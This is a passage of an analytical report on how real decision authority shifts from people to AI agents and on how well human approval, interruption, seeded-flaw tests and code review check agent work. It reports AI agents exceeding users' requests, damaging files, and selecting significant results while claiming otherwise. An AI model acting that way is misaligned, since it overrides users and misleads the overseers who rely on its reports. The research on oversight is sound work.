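In the original model, this loss of control has a benefit, because subordinates who expect their proposals to go through put more effort into finding good ones. An AI system's effort doesn't depend on that expectation, so an organisation that lets real authority pass to AI can't count on getting more initiative in return.

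### How a better AI reduces human effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a person and an AI who work on the same decision. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E, with no extra effort. The person must make an effort to find out anything, and prefers a somewhat different option from the one that is best for the organisation. The organisation gives one of them the final say, and the other reports any findings.

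In the simplest version of the model, the person's effort, which is also their chance of finding out, is:

> effort when the person has the final say = 1 − β × E
>
> effort when the AI has the final say = 1 − E

β is the fraction of the person's own benefit that they still get if the AI's choice goes ahead. Because β is at most 1, people try at least as hard when they have the final say. But in both cases they try less hard as the AI improves, a problem that Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

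These formulas show how real authority can shift without a change in the rules. Suppose that the person always has the final say and that β is 0.8. With an AI that finds the best option half the time, the person's effort is 0.6, and the AI's recommendation settles 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of decisions. If the AI improved to 90% and the person's effort stayed at 0.6, its recommendation would settle 36% of decisions. But the person's effort falls to 0.28, so the AI's share rises to about 65%. More than half of the increase comes from the person's reduced effort.

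An imperfect AI can even leave the organisation worse off. In a simple example, the organisation's best option is worth 100 to it and the person's favourite is worth 90. Without AI, the person always finds their favourite, so the organisation gets 90. If the organisation gives the final say to an AI that succeeds half the time, the person makes half the effort. The organisation then gets 50 from the AI's successes and 22.5 from the person, a total of 72.5. The AI would have to succeed in about 89% of cases for the organisation to break even. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI, or one whose choices the person dislikes, to keep the person working.

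This theoretical result assumes that people know how good the AI is. Handlers who overestimate the AI would make even less effort than the model implies, and those who distrust it would make more. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real employees respond.

### Authority drift in three cases

Authority drift is a shift of real authority to AI while formal authority stays where it was. Both models allow for it because real authority depends on who knows what, which can change without anyone reassigning the right to decide. Drift may improve decisions, for example if handlers had been favouring claimants they liked. The term describes only how control moved, so the effect of drift on decisions needs a separate assessment.

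Handlers nearly always accept the AI's proposal. This is drift if they have stopped working out their own figure, but not if they still do and the AI usually arrives at the same one. The approval rate (the fraction of proposals they accept) hardly distinguishes these cases. If an informed handler would agree with the AI on 95% of claims, the approval rate rises only from 97% to 99.5% over the winter described above, while the AI's control of settlements more than doubles.

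Management can contribute to this kind of drift without noticing. In the workplace interviews in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), one participant said that "the AI recommendation becomes the starting point", and organisations expected staff to use it that way. A handler who starts from a proposed $7,000 may never form an independent view of the claim. Staff turnover makes the change harder to notice, because a handler hired after the winter has never done the job differently. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks and override the recommendation. A handler with four minutes per file does not have time to do all of this, despite being entitled to.

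**The AI chooses which options the handler sees.** Suppose the AI suggests settlements of $6,000, $7,000 and $8,000 for a back injury, and the handler studies the file and picks one. The handler seems to make the decision, and may often reject the AI's first option. But if the claim might justify $12,000, or a second medical opinion before any offer, the AI has already made the more important choice by leaving those options out. This is drift if handlers used to draw up the options themselves. If an older program drew them up, the handlers lost that control years ago, and the AI has only replaced the program.

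Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as one way to measure real authority. They warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect superiors to reject. A similar problem arises when an AI offers a menu of options, because its handler can't overrule the omission of an option they never thought of. A menu can therefore give the AI more real authority than a single suggestion, although it is one level lower on the engineers' ten-level scale.

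Some of this authority may belong to the AI's developer. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested an open model before and after alignment, the training that instils values such as honesty and avoiding harm. After alignment, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. An insurer can rewrite its prompts but can't undo a vendor's training, so the AI may seldom offer some options, whatever the insurer asks for. Park used invented scenarios, many with only two options, and the evidence on commercial models is indirect because their developers don't release the pre-alignment versions.

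**Managers formally let the AI pay small claims.** Formal and real authority move together here, and the managers choose the change, so this isn't drift. Aghion and Tirole likewise distinguish giving up authority voluntarily from rubber-stamping. If managers can stop or reverse payments afterwards, the arrangement resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the superior can take a decision back at a cost. Handlers may still have to explain the payments to claimants, which can be unfair to the handlers but isn't drift. *From Tool to Agent* describes workers in a similar position, who had to justify a system's decisions to customers.

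The AI's authority can still widen under such a rule. The managers allowed the AI to pay claims below $500, but the AI also decides what each claim is worth. If it values a bicycle at $480 when a handler would have valued it at $550, it brings the claim under its own limit. Unless the managers also meant to let it make that valuation, the AI has gained real authority over claims that formally belong to handlers.

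### Who decides in Claude Code sessions

In its June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic tried to measure the decision share directly. A classifier reads each session and works in three steps:

1. It lists all the meaningful decisions.
2. It sorts them into planning, which covers the goal, the general approach and the test for being finished, and execution, which covers details such as the programming language, the code itself, the files it affects and the commands Claude runs.
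3. It attributes each decision to either the user or Claude.

Suppose a handler asks Claude Code for a program that finds repair invoices submitted twice. The handler decides to build the program, to compare invoice numbers and amounts, and to stop once it finds the 12 duplicates the department already knows about. Claude suggests comparing company names as well. If the classifier lists these four planning decisions, the handler's share is 75%. Claude then chooses the programming language, how to read the files and how to compare the names, so the handler's share of execution decisions is zero.

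On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how.

The number of actions Claude took per prompt fits this division. Claude averaged about ten actions and 2,400 words of output per prompt. It took about eight actions per prompt in sessions where users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. This gives the classifier some support, because the action counts come from a session's structure and the decision labels come from its content. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, which is more than most users could follow one by one.

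The work itself changed considerably between October 2025 and April 2026:

| Kind of work | Share of sessions, October 2025 | Share of sessions, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% over the same months. Anthropic estimated what each job would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings as a guide. It considers the estimates too coarse to read as dollar amounts but useful for comparisons over time. The value rose by about 43% for building something new, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing code. All three exceed the overall 27%, so other kinds of work must have gained less, or people must have shifted towards lower-value work, or both.

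If people hand over more valuable work, the decisions Claude makes within it probably matter more. But the study doesn't show whether Claude's share of decisions grew, because the 70% and 20% are averages over all seven months. If Claude's share of planning decisions had doubled from 20% to 40%, the average could still be 30%, the same as if it had stayed at 30% throughout. The averages can still serve as a baseline for detecting later changes.

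Anthropic also looked at how success varied with users' expertise. Only 15% of sessions with novices reached verified success, meaning the user's goal was met and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. For users with intermediate or higher expertise, the figure was 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached verified success. These figures compare similar kinds of work of similar value. Being a programmer by profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did so 29% of the time.

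This roughly fits Aghion and Tirole's account, since a user who can't tell a good result from a bad one has little control over it. But expertise is judged partly by whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a session that goes badly for other reasons could make its user look like a novice and exaggerate the gap.

### What a count of decisions leaves out

Anthropic's classifier counts decisions without weighing them by their consequences. An invented claim for $8,000 of water damage shows how much this can matter.

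| Decision | Who makes it | Difference it makes to the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with the claim before the weekend | Handler | $0 |
| Use the short version of the letter | Handler | $0 |
| Pay by bank transfer | Handler | $0 |
| Accept a repair quote $500 above the cheapest | Handler | $500 |
| Treat the leak as sudden, so that the policy covers it | AI | $8,000 |

The AI makes 20% of the decisions. Weighted by money, its share is $8,000 out of $8,500, or 94%. Such weights are approximate, because decisions depend on one another (the repair quote is irrelevant if the policy doesn't cover the leak) and because money isn't the only consequence. Even so, rough weights would be more informative than counting the choice of letter and the decision on coverage equally.

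A transcript may also contain no trace of an important choice. In an experiment in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a full list of the features a program needed but no guidance on how to structure it. In three trials it delivered every feature and defaulted to a simple structure with shared data storage. An automated judge gave these programs 5.08 points on average, compared with 8.42 when the prompt also described the structure in prose. The user never chose the simple structure, and the agent may never have mentioned it as a choice. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues, who documented how coding agents make structural decisions that nobody reviews as decisions. They also found that the wording of a prompt alone can change the resulting system's structure.

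One remedy is to have the agent raise such choices before it acts. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool in which the agent asks the programmer to make design decisions, records them and links each one to the behaviour it requires of the code. This would make a count of decisions more complete. It would probably also change the count, because users would make decisions they had unknowingly left to the agent.

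The classifier has no category for joint decisions either. If Claude proposes a plan and the user types "yes", attributing the decision to either of them is defensible, but attributing it to the user could make someone who approves everything look like the author of every plan. Anthropic checked its labels for kinds of work against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had changed some code. But these records don't show whose idea a change was, so they can't validate the attribution of decisions.

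For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed 171 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked who should do each of 19 tasks, on a five-point scale from the human alone to the agent alone, so respondents could choose joint work.

| Task | Mainly or only the human | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
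| Judging whether a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Defining what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Splitting work into pieces that a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Writing code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |

Ververs and colleagues had expected users to assign both choosing relevant information and splitting up work to humans, because four prominent early adopters had done so in their 2025 writing. Users now treated both tasks as shared between humans and AI. These tasks determine what a reviewer sees, so developers could keep the final say over what ships, as nearly all of them want to, and still lose some of the information they need to use it effectively.

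This comparison is weak evidence of a trend because it sets the writings of four experts against a survey of different people, recruited mainly through personal contacts and LinkedIn. The researchers also asked who *should* do each task, not who does it. A developer who believes humans should judge whether a change is ready may still approve it without reading it.

Leaving out non-interactive use, as Anthropic's study does, can also distort the decision share. People may have planned such work carefully when they set it up, but the agent makes nearly all the decisions in each run. If a company automated its most routine sessions, they would disappear from the sample. The agent's measured share could then stay at 30% of planning decisions and 80% of execution decisions while its actual share of the company's decisions grew.

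### Can planning and execution be separated?

Anthropic's division is reassuring only if the person's plan largely determines the result. This is roughly true when someone asks an agent to fix a program that crashes when a customer's name contains an apostrophe. The agent can write the repair in several ways, but they all have to stop the crash.

In data analysis, it is harder to tell who makes the decisions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the rest to them. The agents ran 4,946 analyses across three datasets, and a separate AI auditor accepted 3,303 as methodologically valid. Even the valid analyses gave estimates ranging from negative to positive on whether people who watch more TV news show a tighter link between their ideology and their policy views. The differences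 came from the agents' choices, such as which other variables to include and whether to combine data from several years, so these choices determined the answer to a question that a person had set.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also found that results can differ between runs with the same prompt and settings, but it tested one task on one dataset and did not let the models revise their work.

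Some of these choices might count as planning under Anthropic's definition, which includes "which approach to take", but what counts as an approach depends on who is judging. Choosing a regression method is a choice of approach to a statistician but a technical detail to a manager who wants to know whether sales went up. In the invented search for duplicate invoices, "compare the company names" sounds like a plan, while treating "J. Smith Plumbing" and "John Smith Ltd" as the same firm looks like a detail of the code, even though it may decide whether an honest plumber is suspected of fraud.

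The problem is greatest in work that requires a lot of judgment, where the agent chooses among many acceptable results as it goes. An organisation that moves from routine coding to this kind of work could therefore give the agent more control over outcomes while its own shares of planning and execution decisions stay the same.

Running an agent repeatedly can show how much its choices affect the results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" from simulated data that contained no real effects. Valid tests chosen in advance would have given a statistically significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of runs and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. The agents chose both what to test and how to test it, so planning and execution both contributed to these rates.

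To detect such selection, Gunsilius and colleagues reset an agent and rerun it on parts of the data. They compare how often the agent picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it does so overall. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. In other runs, agents selected results strongly while claiming that they did not. A classifier that relies on a transcript could therefore record a choice as careful and neutral when the agent had based it on the results.

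The invented department could give its AI the same injury claim 20 times with the same instructions. If the proposed settlements range from $4,000 to $9,000, the instructions leave most of the decision to the AI, however much of the planning the handlers do. If all 20 are close to $5,000, the AI may still be making the same unstated assumption each time, such as that the claimant will return to work within a month. The department would have to change that assumption and run the claim again to see how much the proposed settlement depends on it.

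## How closely people check the work

A bad assumption in a settlement proposal does little harm if a handler reliably notices it. People can approve or refuse each action before the agent takes it, watch and interrupt while it works, or review the result afterwards. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They found that practitioners mix these methods and adjust them to the risk, the time pressure and their trust in the agent. People who check less at one point may be checking more at another, so measuring whether they check less overall takes more than one rate.

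### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Even before auto mode became Claude Code's default in August 2026, users could choose full auto-approval, which turns off approval requests for a whole session. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the rate passed 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

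Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the change less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since interruptions nearly doubled but 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without one.

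Approvals and interruptions are also hard to weigh against each other. Suppose a handler in the invented claims department uses an agent that takes ten actions per turn, all of which need approval. If the handler switches to auto-approval, over 100 turns they give up 1,000 chances to refuse an action and, if the averages apply, interrupt the agent four more times. This is a large loss of control if they used to read the requests, but hardly any if they clicked "approve" without looking.

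The averages don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. If experienced users never interrupted in the 40% of sessions with auto-approval, and interrupted 15% of turns in the other 60%, the overall rate would still be 9% (assuming equally long sessions). Comparing interruption rates in sessions with and without auto-approval would test Anthropic's reading directly.

Many interruptions are not checks on the work. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was supplying missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to correct or inform Claude in only about 3% of turns.

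"Experienced" also has an unusual meaning here, because the sample covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day, weekends included. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also attempt harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions.

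Records from Anthropic's API suggest that people are less involved in complex work. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Possible explanations are that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

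The classifier tends to overestimate human involvement, so both percentages are upper bounds. "Some form of involvement" is also a looser standard than checking. But customers may still review the finished work, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

A survey gives some support to the less favourable reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work and how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. It found no sign that experienced users compensated for giving more autonomy, either by checking the remaining requests more closely or by using more safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. In 48 of 77 comparisons, users who gave more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, although the correlations were modest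 (0.16 to 0.43).

Developers who said they checked an agent's code carefully weren't clearly more careful about checking its actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because an action can do damage that never appears in the code, for example by exposing a password. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

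In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. These are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions, many because respondents had answered too quickly. Some users probably do monitor actively, but the evidence doesn't support treating a rising interruption rate as proof that this monitoring makes up for the approvals people have given up.

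### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

The rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%, but this doesn't necessarily mean users became less careful. A better model proposes fewer bad actions, so there is less to reject. Careless users may also have turned the prompts off, which would remove them from the calculation and lower the rate.

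Even if nothing else changed, the rejection rate alone would be a poor measure of how well people check the work. Suppose the AI in the invented department proposes 1,000 settlements, 30 of which are flawed, and the handlers reject 30. They may have studied the files, or they may have rejected proposals more or less at random to appear to be checking.

| Invented figures | Attentive handlers | Handlers who reject at random |
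|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals rejected | 24 | about 1 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 6 | about 29 |
| Flawed proposals accepted | 6 | about 29 |
| **Approval rate** | 97% | 97% |
| **Share of flaws caught** | 80% | about 3% |

The useful quantity is in the last row:

> share of flaws caught = flawed proposals rejected ÷ all flawed proposals

Handlers who reject 3% of proposals at random catch about 3% of the flawed ones. The department can't calculate the share of flawed proposals caught from its ordinary records, because it doesn't know how many of the 970 accepted proposals were flawed. Complaints from claimants reveal some flaws, but rarely overpayments.

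A seeded-flaw test gets around this by planting known errors in AI output to see how many the reviewers catch. The invented department could run one as follows:

1. An experienced handler takes 40 sound proposals and puts one realistic error into each, such as a misread policy limit or a depreciation table from the wrong year.
2. The department mixes them into the normal queue over three months. The handlers know that such tests take place, but not which files belong to them.
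3. The software records whether each handler accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, and holds back any payment on a planted file.
4. The department calculates the share of planted errors caught, and separately the share of sound proposals rejected. Without the second figure, a handler who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Forty files are plenty to tell the two groups in the table apart, since attentive handlers would catch about 32 and random ones about one. They are too few to track gradual change. If the handlers caught 32 of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. To detect a drop from 80% to 70% reliably, the department would need nearly 300 planted files in each period.

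The result also depends on which errors the department plants and how often. A payment of $80,000 for a bicycle is easy to spot, so a test full of such errors would make the handlers look better than they are. If every fifth file contained a planted error, handlers would soon learn to check more carefully than they do on a normal day, when 3% of proposals are flawed. The best planted errors are copies of mistakes the AI has made, planted about as often as those mistakes naturally occur.

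### Anthropic's case for automatic approval

Anthropic justified the new default by arguing that users had come to click through permission prompts out of habit, which protected them less than auto mode's automated check would. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. This difference is at most weak evidence of habitual approval, because people can disagree with a plan about what to build, whereas most permission prompts concern routine commands that an attentive person would approve too.

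Anthropic's figures on how people avoid the prompts are more convincing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links such habits to damage. Of 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 involved users who had approved everything automatically. In 31 reports, part of the problem was that the prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often auto-approval leads to damage.

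Anthropic's main evidence is a seeded-flaw test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Testers who met it early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This decline is what one would expect if repeated requests wear people out, and it makes ignorance of dangerous commands a less complete explanation for the misses.

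Keeping a person as a second check behind the automated one would have added very little in this test. People caught 143 commands, and auto mode had missed only six of those. Auto mode missed 116 commands overall, so the testers caught about 5% of its misses. Together, the two would have caught 89.6%.

The test probably underestimates careful users, because the testers worked in a special environment instead of on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic, which developed the automated check and chose the comparison, also sells the product and so has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often. It advertises that Team and Enterprise customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program).

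In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the automated check missed 17%. Anthropic called this "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action manually. In the August announcement, it still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the systems may flag sessions in the two modes at different rates. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the flagged sessions with such harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and a slightly higher 0.072% of all auto mode sessions.

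Auto mode may well be safer than what typical users were doing. But now that it is the default, the approval rate can't be used to track trends, because most actions no longer reach a person. Suppose the invented department's agent takes 1,000 actions a week, and handlers used to approve 970 of them. After the department introduces an automated check, 980 actions pass without human review and 20 reach a handler, who approves 12. The approval rate falls from 97% to 60%, even though people now check far fewer actions.

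| Measure (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a person reviewed | 1,000 | 20 |
| Actions a person refused | 30 | 8 |
| Approval rate, counting only people's decisions | 97% | 60% |
| Approval rate, counting automatic approvals too | 97% | 99.2% |

The handlers may be judging each request exactly as they did before, while the share of actions that anyone looks at has dropped from 100% to 2%. But the first way of calculating the rate makes them look much stricter, and the second makes them look slightly more lenient. A department that wants a usable series has to report separately how many actions a person approved, how many the software approved and how many nobody reviewed.

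### How readily people defer to AI

Laboratory experiments on advice resemble seeded-flaw tests, since researchers knowingly give participants some wrong AI answers. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles whose obvious answer tends to be wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

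PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, people without AI solved about 46% of the puzzles. Accuracy rose to 71% when the assistant was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time. An approval rate of 80–90% would therefore have hidden that people barely distinguished good advice from bad.

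The 80% figure overstates the harm, though. More than half of the answers were wrong even without AI, so many people who followed bad advice would have made a mistake anyway. The 15-point drop in accuracy is a better estimate of the harm.

People who know the subject resist bad advice more often, but far from always. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The experiment probably doesn't resemble practice with a good system, where errors are rarer and radiologists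 have less reason to become suspicious.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample of the general public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. These percentages are not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%, which covers only wrong advice given to people who had chosen to consult the AI. The cadets were better than the public at rejecting bad advice but seemed no less reluctant to follow good advice.

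The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment, published as *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. In the invented department, handlers will probably let more errors through if accepting a proposal takes one click and changing it means filling in a form with a written reason, even if management introduced the form to encourage careful decisions.

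How a request is presented may explain part of the gap between Anthropic's 13.6% and a much higher figure in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

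The prompts described each action in everyday language, for example buying a $25 airport lounge pass, so participants could understand them without knowing any commands. Seven of the 18 prompts involved overreach, a high rate that was likely to put people on their guard, and participants had little time to tire over 18 prompts. Overreach is also not always an error. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

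Yan's results also give reason to doubt that people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach actions, no better than people who saw all 18 actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreach actions the assistant asked about. Some people in this group joined after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

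Evidence from real workplaces is less one-sided. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one study followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that other studies found frequent overrides. The 70% rate shows that the judges didn't follow the tool blindly but, like any approval rate, it doesn't show whether they overruled the tool when it was wrong or when it was right. According to the review, some of them outperformed the algorithm.

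*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, tested whether doctors simply adopt what an AI writes. A classifier could barely distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which the researchers took as strong evidence against direct copying. It is weaker evidence that the doctors checked the chatbot's work, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions as the doctors. The trial didn't plant errors, so it can't show how the doctors would have handled a wrong assessment.

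### Human review in open-source AI projects

Organisations need to know whether checking declines over years, but experiments last only an hour or a day. Software projects are a good place to look for such a decline because reviewers leave a public record. When a programmer submits a pull request, a colleague can review it and comment on individual lines before it becomes part of the program.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) mainly propose a way to test whether developers understand the work they are responsible for, but they also analysed these records. They collected accepted pull requests from 2,135 open-source AI projects on GitHub for the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were common in programming, and for October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI involvement from traces such as a note that Claude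 Code had generated a change. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of submitted pull requests had such traces. The true share must be higher, because many tools leave none.

The table leaves out 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. The last two rows are derived from the monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues published.

| Accepted pull requests | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
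|---|---|---|---|
| Share that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, if reviewed | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines changed per reviewed pull request | about 370 | about 600 | about 770 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

People reviewed pull requests without detected AI about as often as before. Pull requests with detected AI got less review, but the gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight projects by regular contributors instead of by pull requests. A few busy projects that use a lot of AI and review less could produce this pattern, even if the typical project treats both kinds of pull request alike.

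Comments per line fell by more than half. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reduced attention, and the decline also appears in a fixed set of 332 projects, so new projects entering the sample don't explain it. But much of the decline comes from pull requests getting larger. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, and reviewers commented equally often whether or not there were traces of AI. Reviewers seem to spend slightly less effort on each pull request than they used to, while each one contains far more code.

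Checks can weaken considerably when files get longer but the time spent reviewing each one stays the same. If a handler in the invented department spends ten minutes on each file, and the files grow from 20 pages to 40, the handler has half as much time per page, despite being just as diligent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents.

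Review declined most clearly for the 42 high-volume accounts, which use automation to submit changes and had at least 300 accepted in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all accepted pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%. When these accounts are included, the share of accepted pull requests that another person reviewed fell from 76% to 68%, even though ordinary contributors' work without detected AI received as much review as before. Bodkin and colleagues did not determine how much of the high-volume work AI had written. Among projects active throughout the study, the review rate for these accounts fell less, to a median of 40%.

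Comments are an imperfect sign of how closely people check a change. A reviewer who reads every line of a 600-line change and finds nothing wrong may leave no more comments than one who approves it after ten seconds. Automated reviewers may also now raise the routine objections first, which would leave people with less to say.

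## What studies inside organisations found

Public records of code review can't show why reviewers changed their habits or whether a manager asked them to. Researchers inside an organisation, or investigators who later get access to its documents, have a better chance of finding out why delegation widened and who agreed to it.

### Anthropic's engineers in 2025

An early example is Anthropic's study of its own staff, published in December 2025. The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them at length. It also used its privacy-preserving analysis tool to label 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025.

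| Claude Code use by Anthropic staff | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input, average per transcript | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Complexity of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Share of transcripts that involve new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share of transcripts that involve design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

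The first row describes the longest run in each transcript, so it doesn't mean that staff typically let Claude take 21 actions before stepping in. Part of the doubling may also come from harder tasks, which need more actions. But harder tasks would normally need more human turns too, and those fell by a third, so staff probably left more to Claude within a task, whether because they trusted it more or because it needed fewer corrections.

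The shares in the last two rows probably did not rise only because staff dropped other uses, since staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, so some of the growth was work that no person had been doing.

Even so, more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Most of them worked alongside Claude and checked its output, particularly when the stakes were high.

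This result is of little use for measuring change because of how Anthropic designed its questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*. Respondents estimated how much of their work they *could* fully delegate, which may differ from how much they did. They chose from five bands, and somebody who went from 2% to 18% would have stayed in the lowest one. Anthropic asked about use and productivity a year earlier but not about full delegation, so there is no trend to compare with the transcripts. It also didn't define "fully delegate", so some respondents may have taken it to mean that nobody checks the result, and others that a light check is enough.

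The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. Still, the interviews explain choices that the transcripts can't. Staff tended to delegate work that was:

- easy to check
- self-contained, so that Claude needed little background
- boring or repetitive
- unimportant enough that the quality of the code didn't matter much
- simple, but in an area they didn't know well

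Employees were less likely to delegate a task to Claude when explaining the context would take longer than doing the task themselves. One engineer said they probably wouldn't use Claude for anything that would take under ten minutes.

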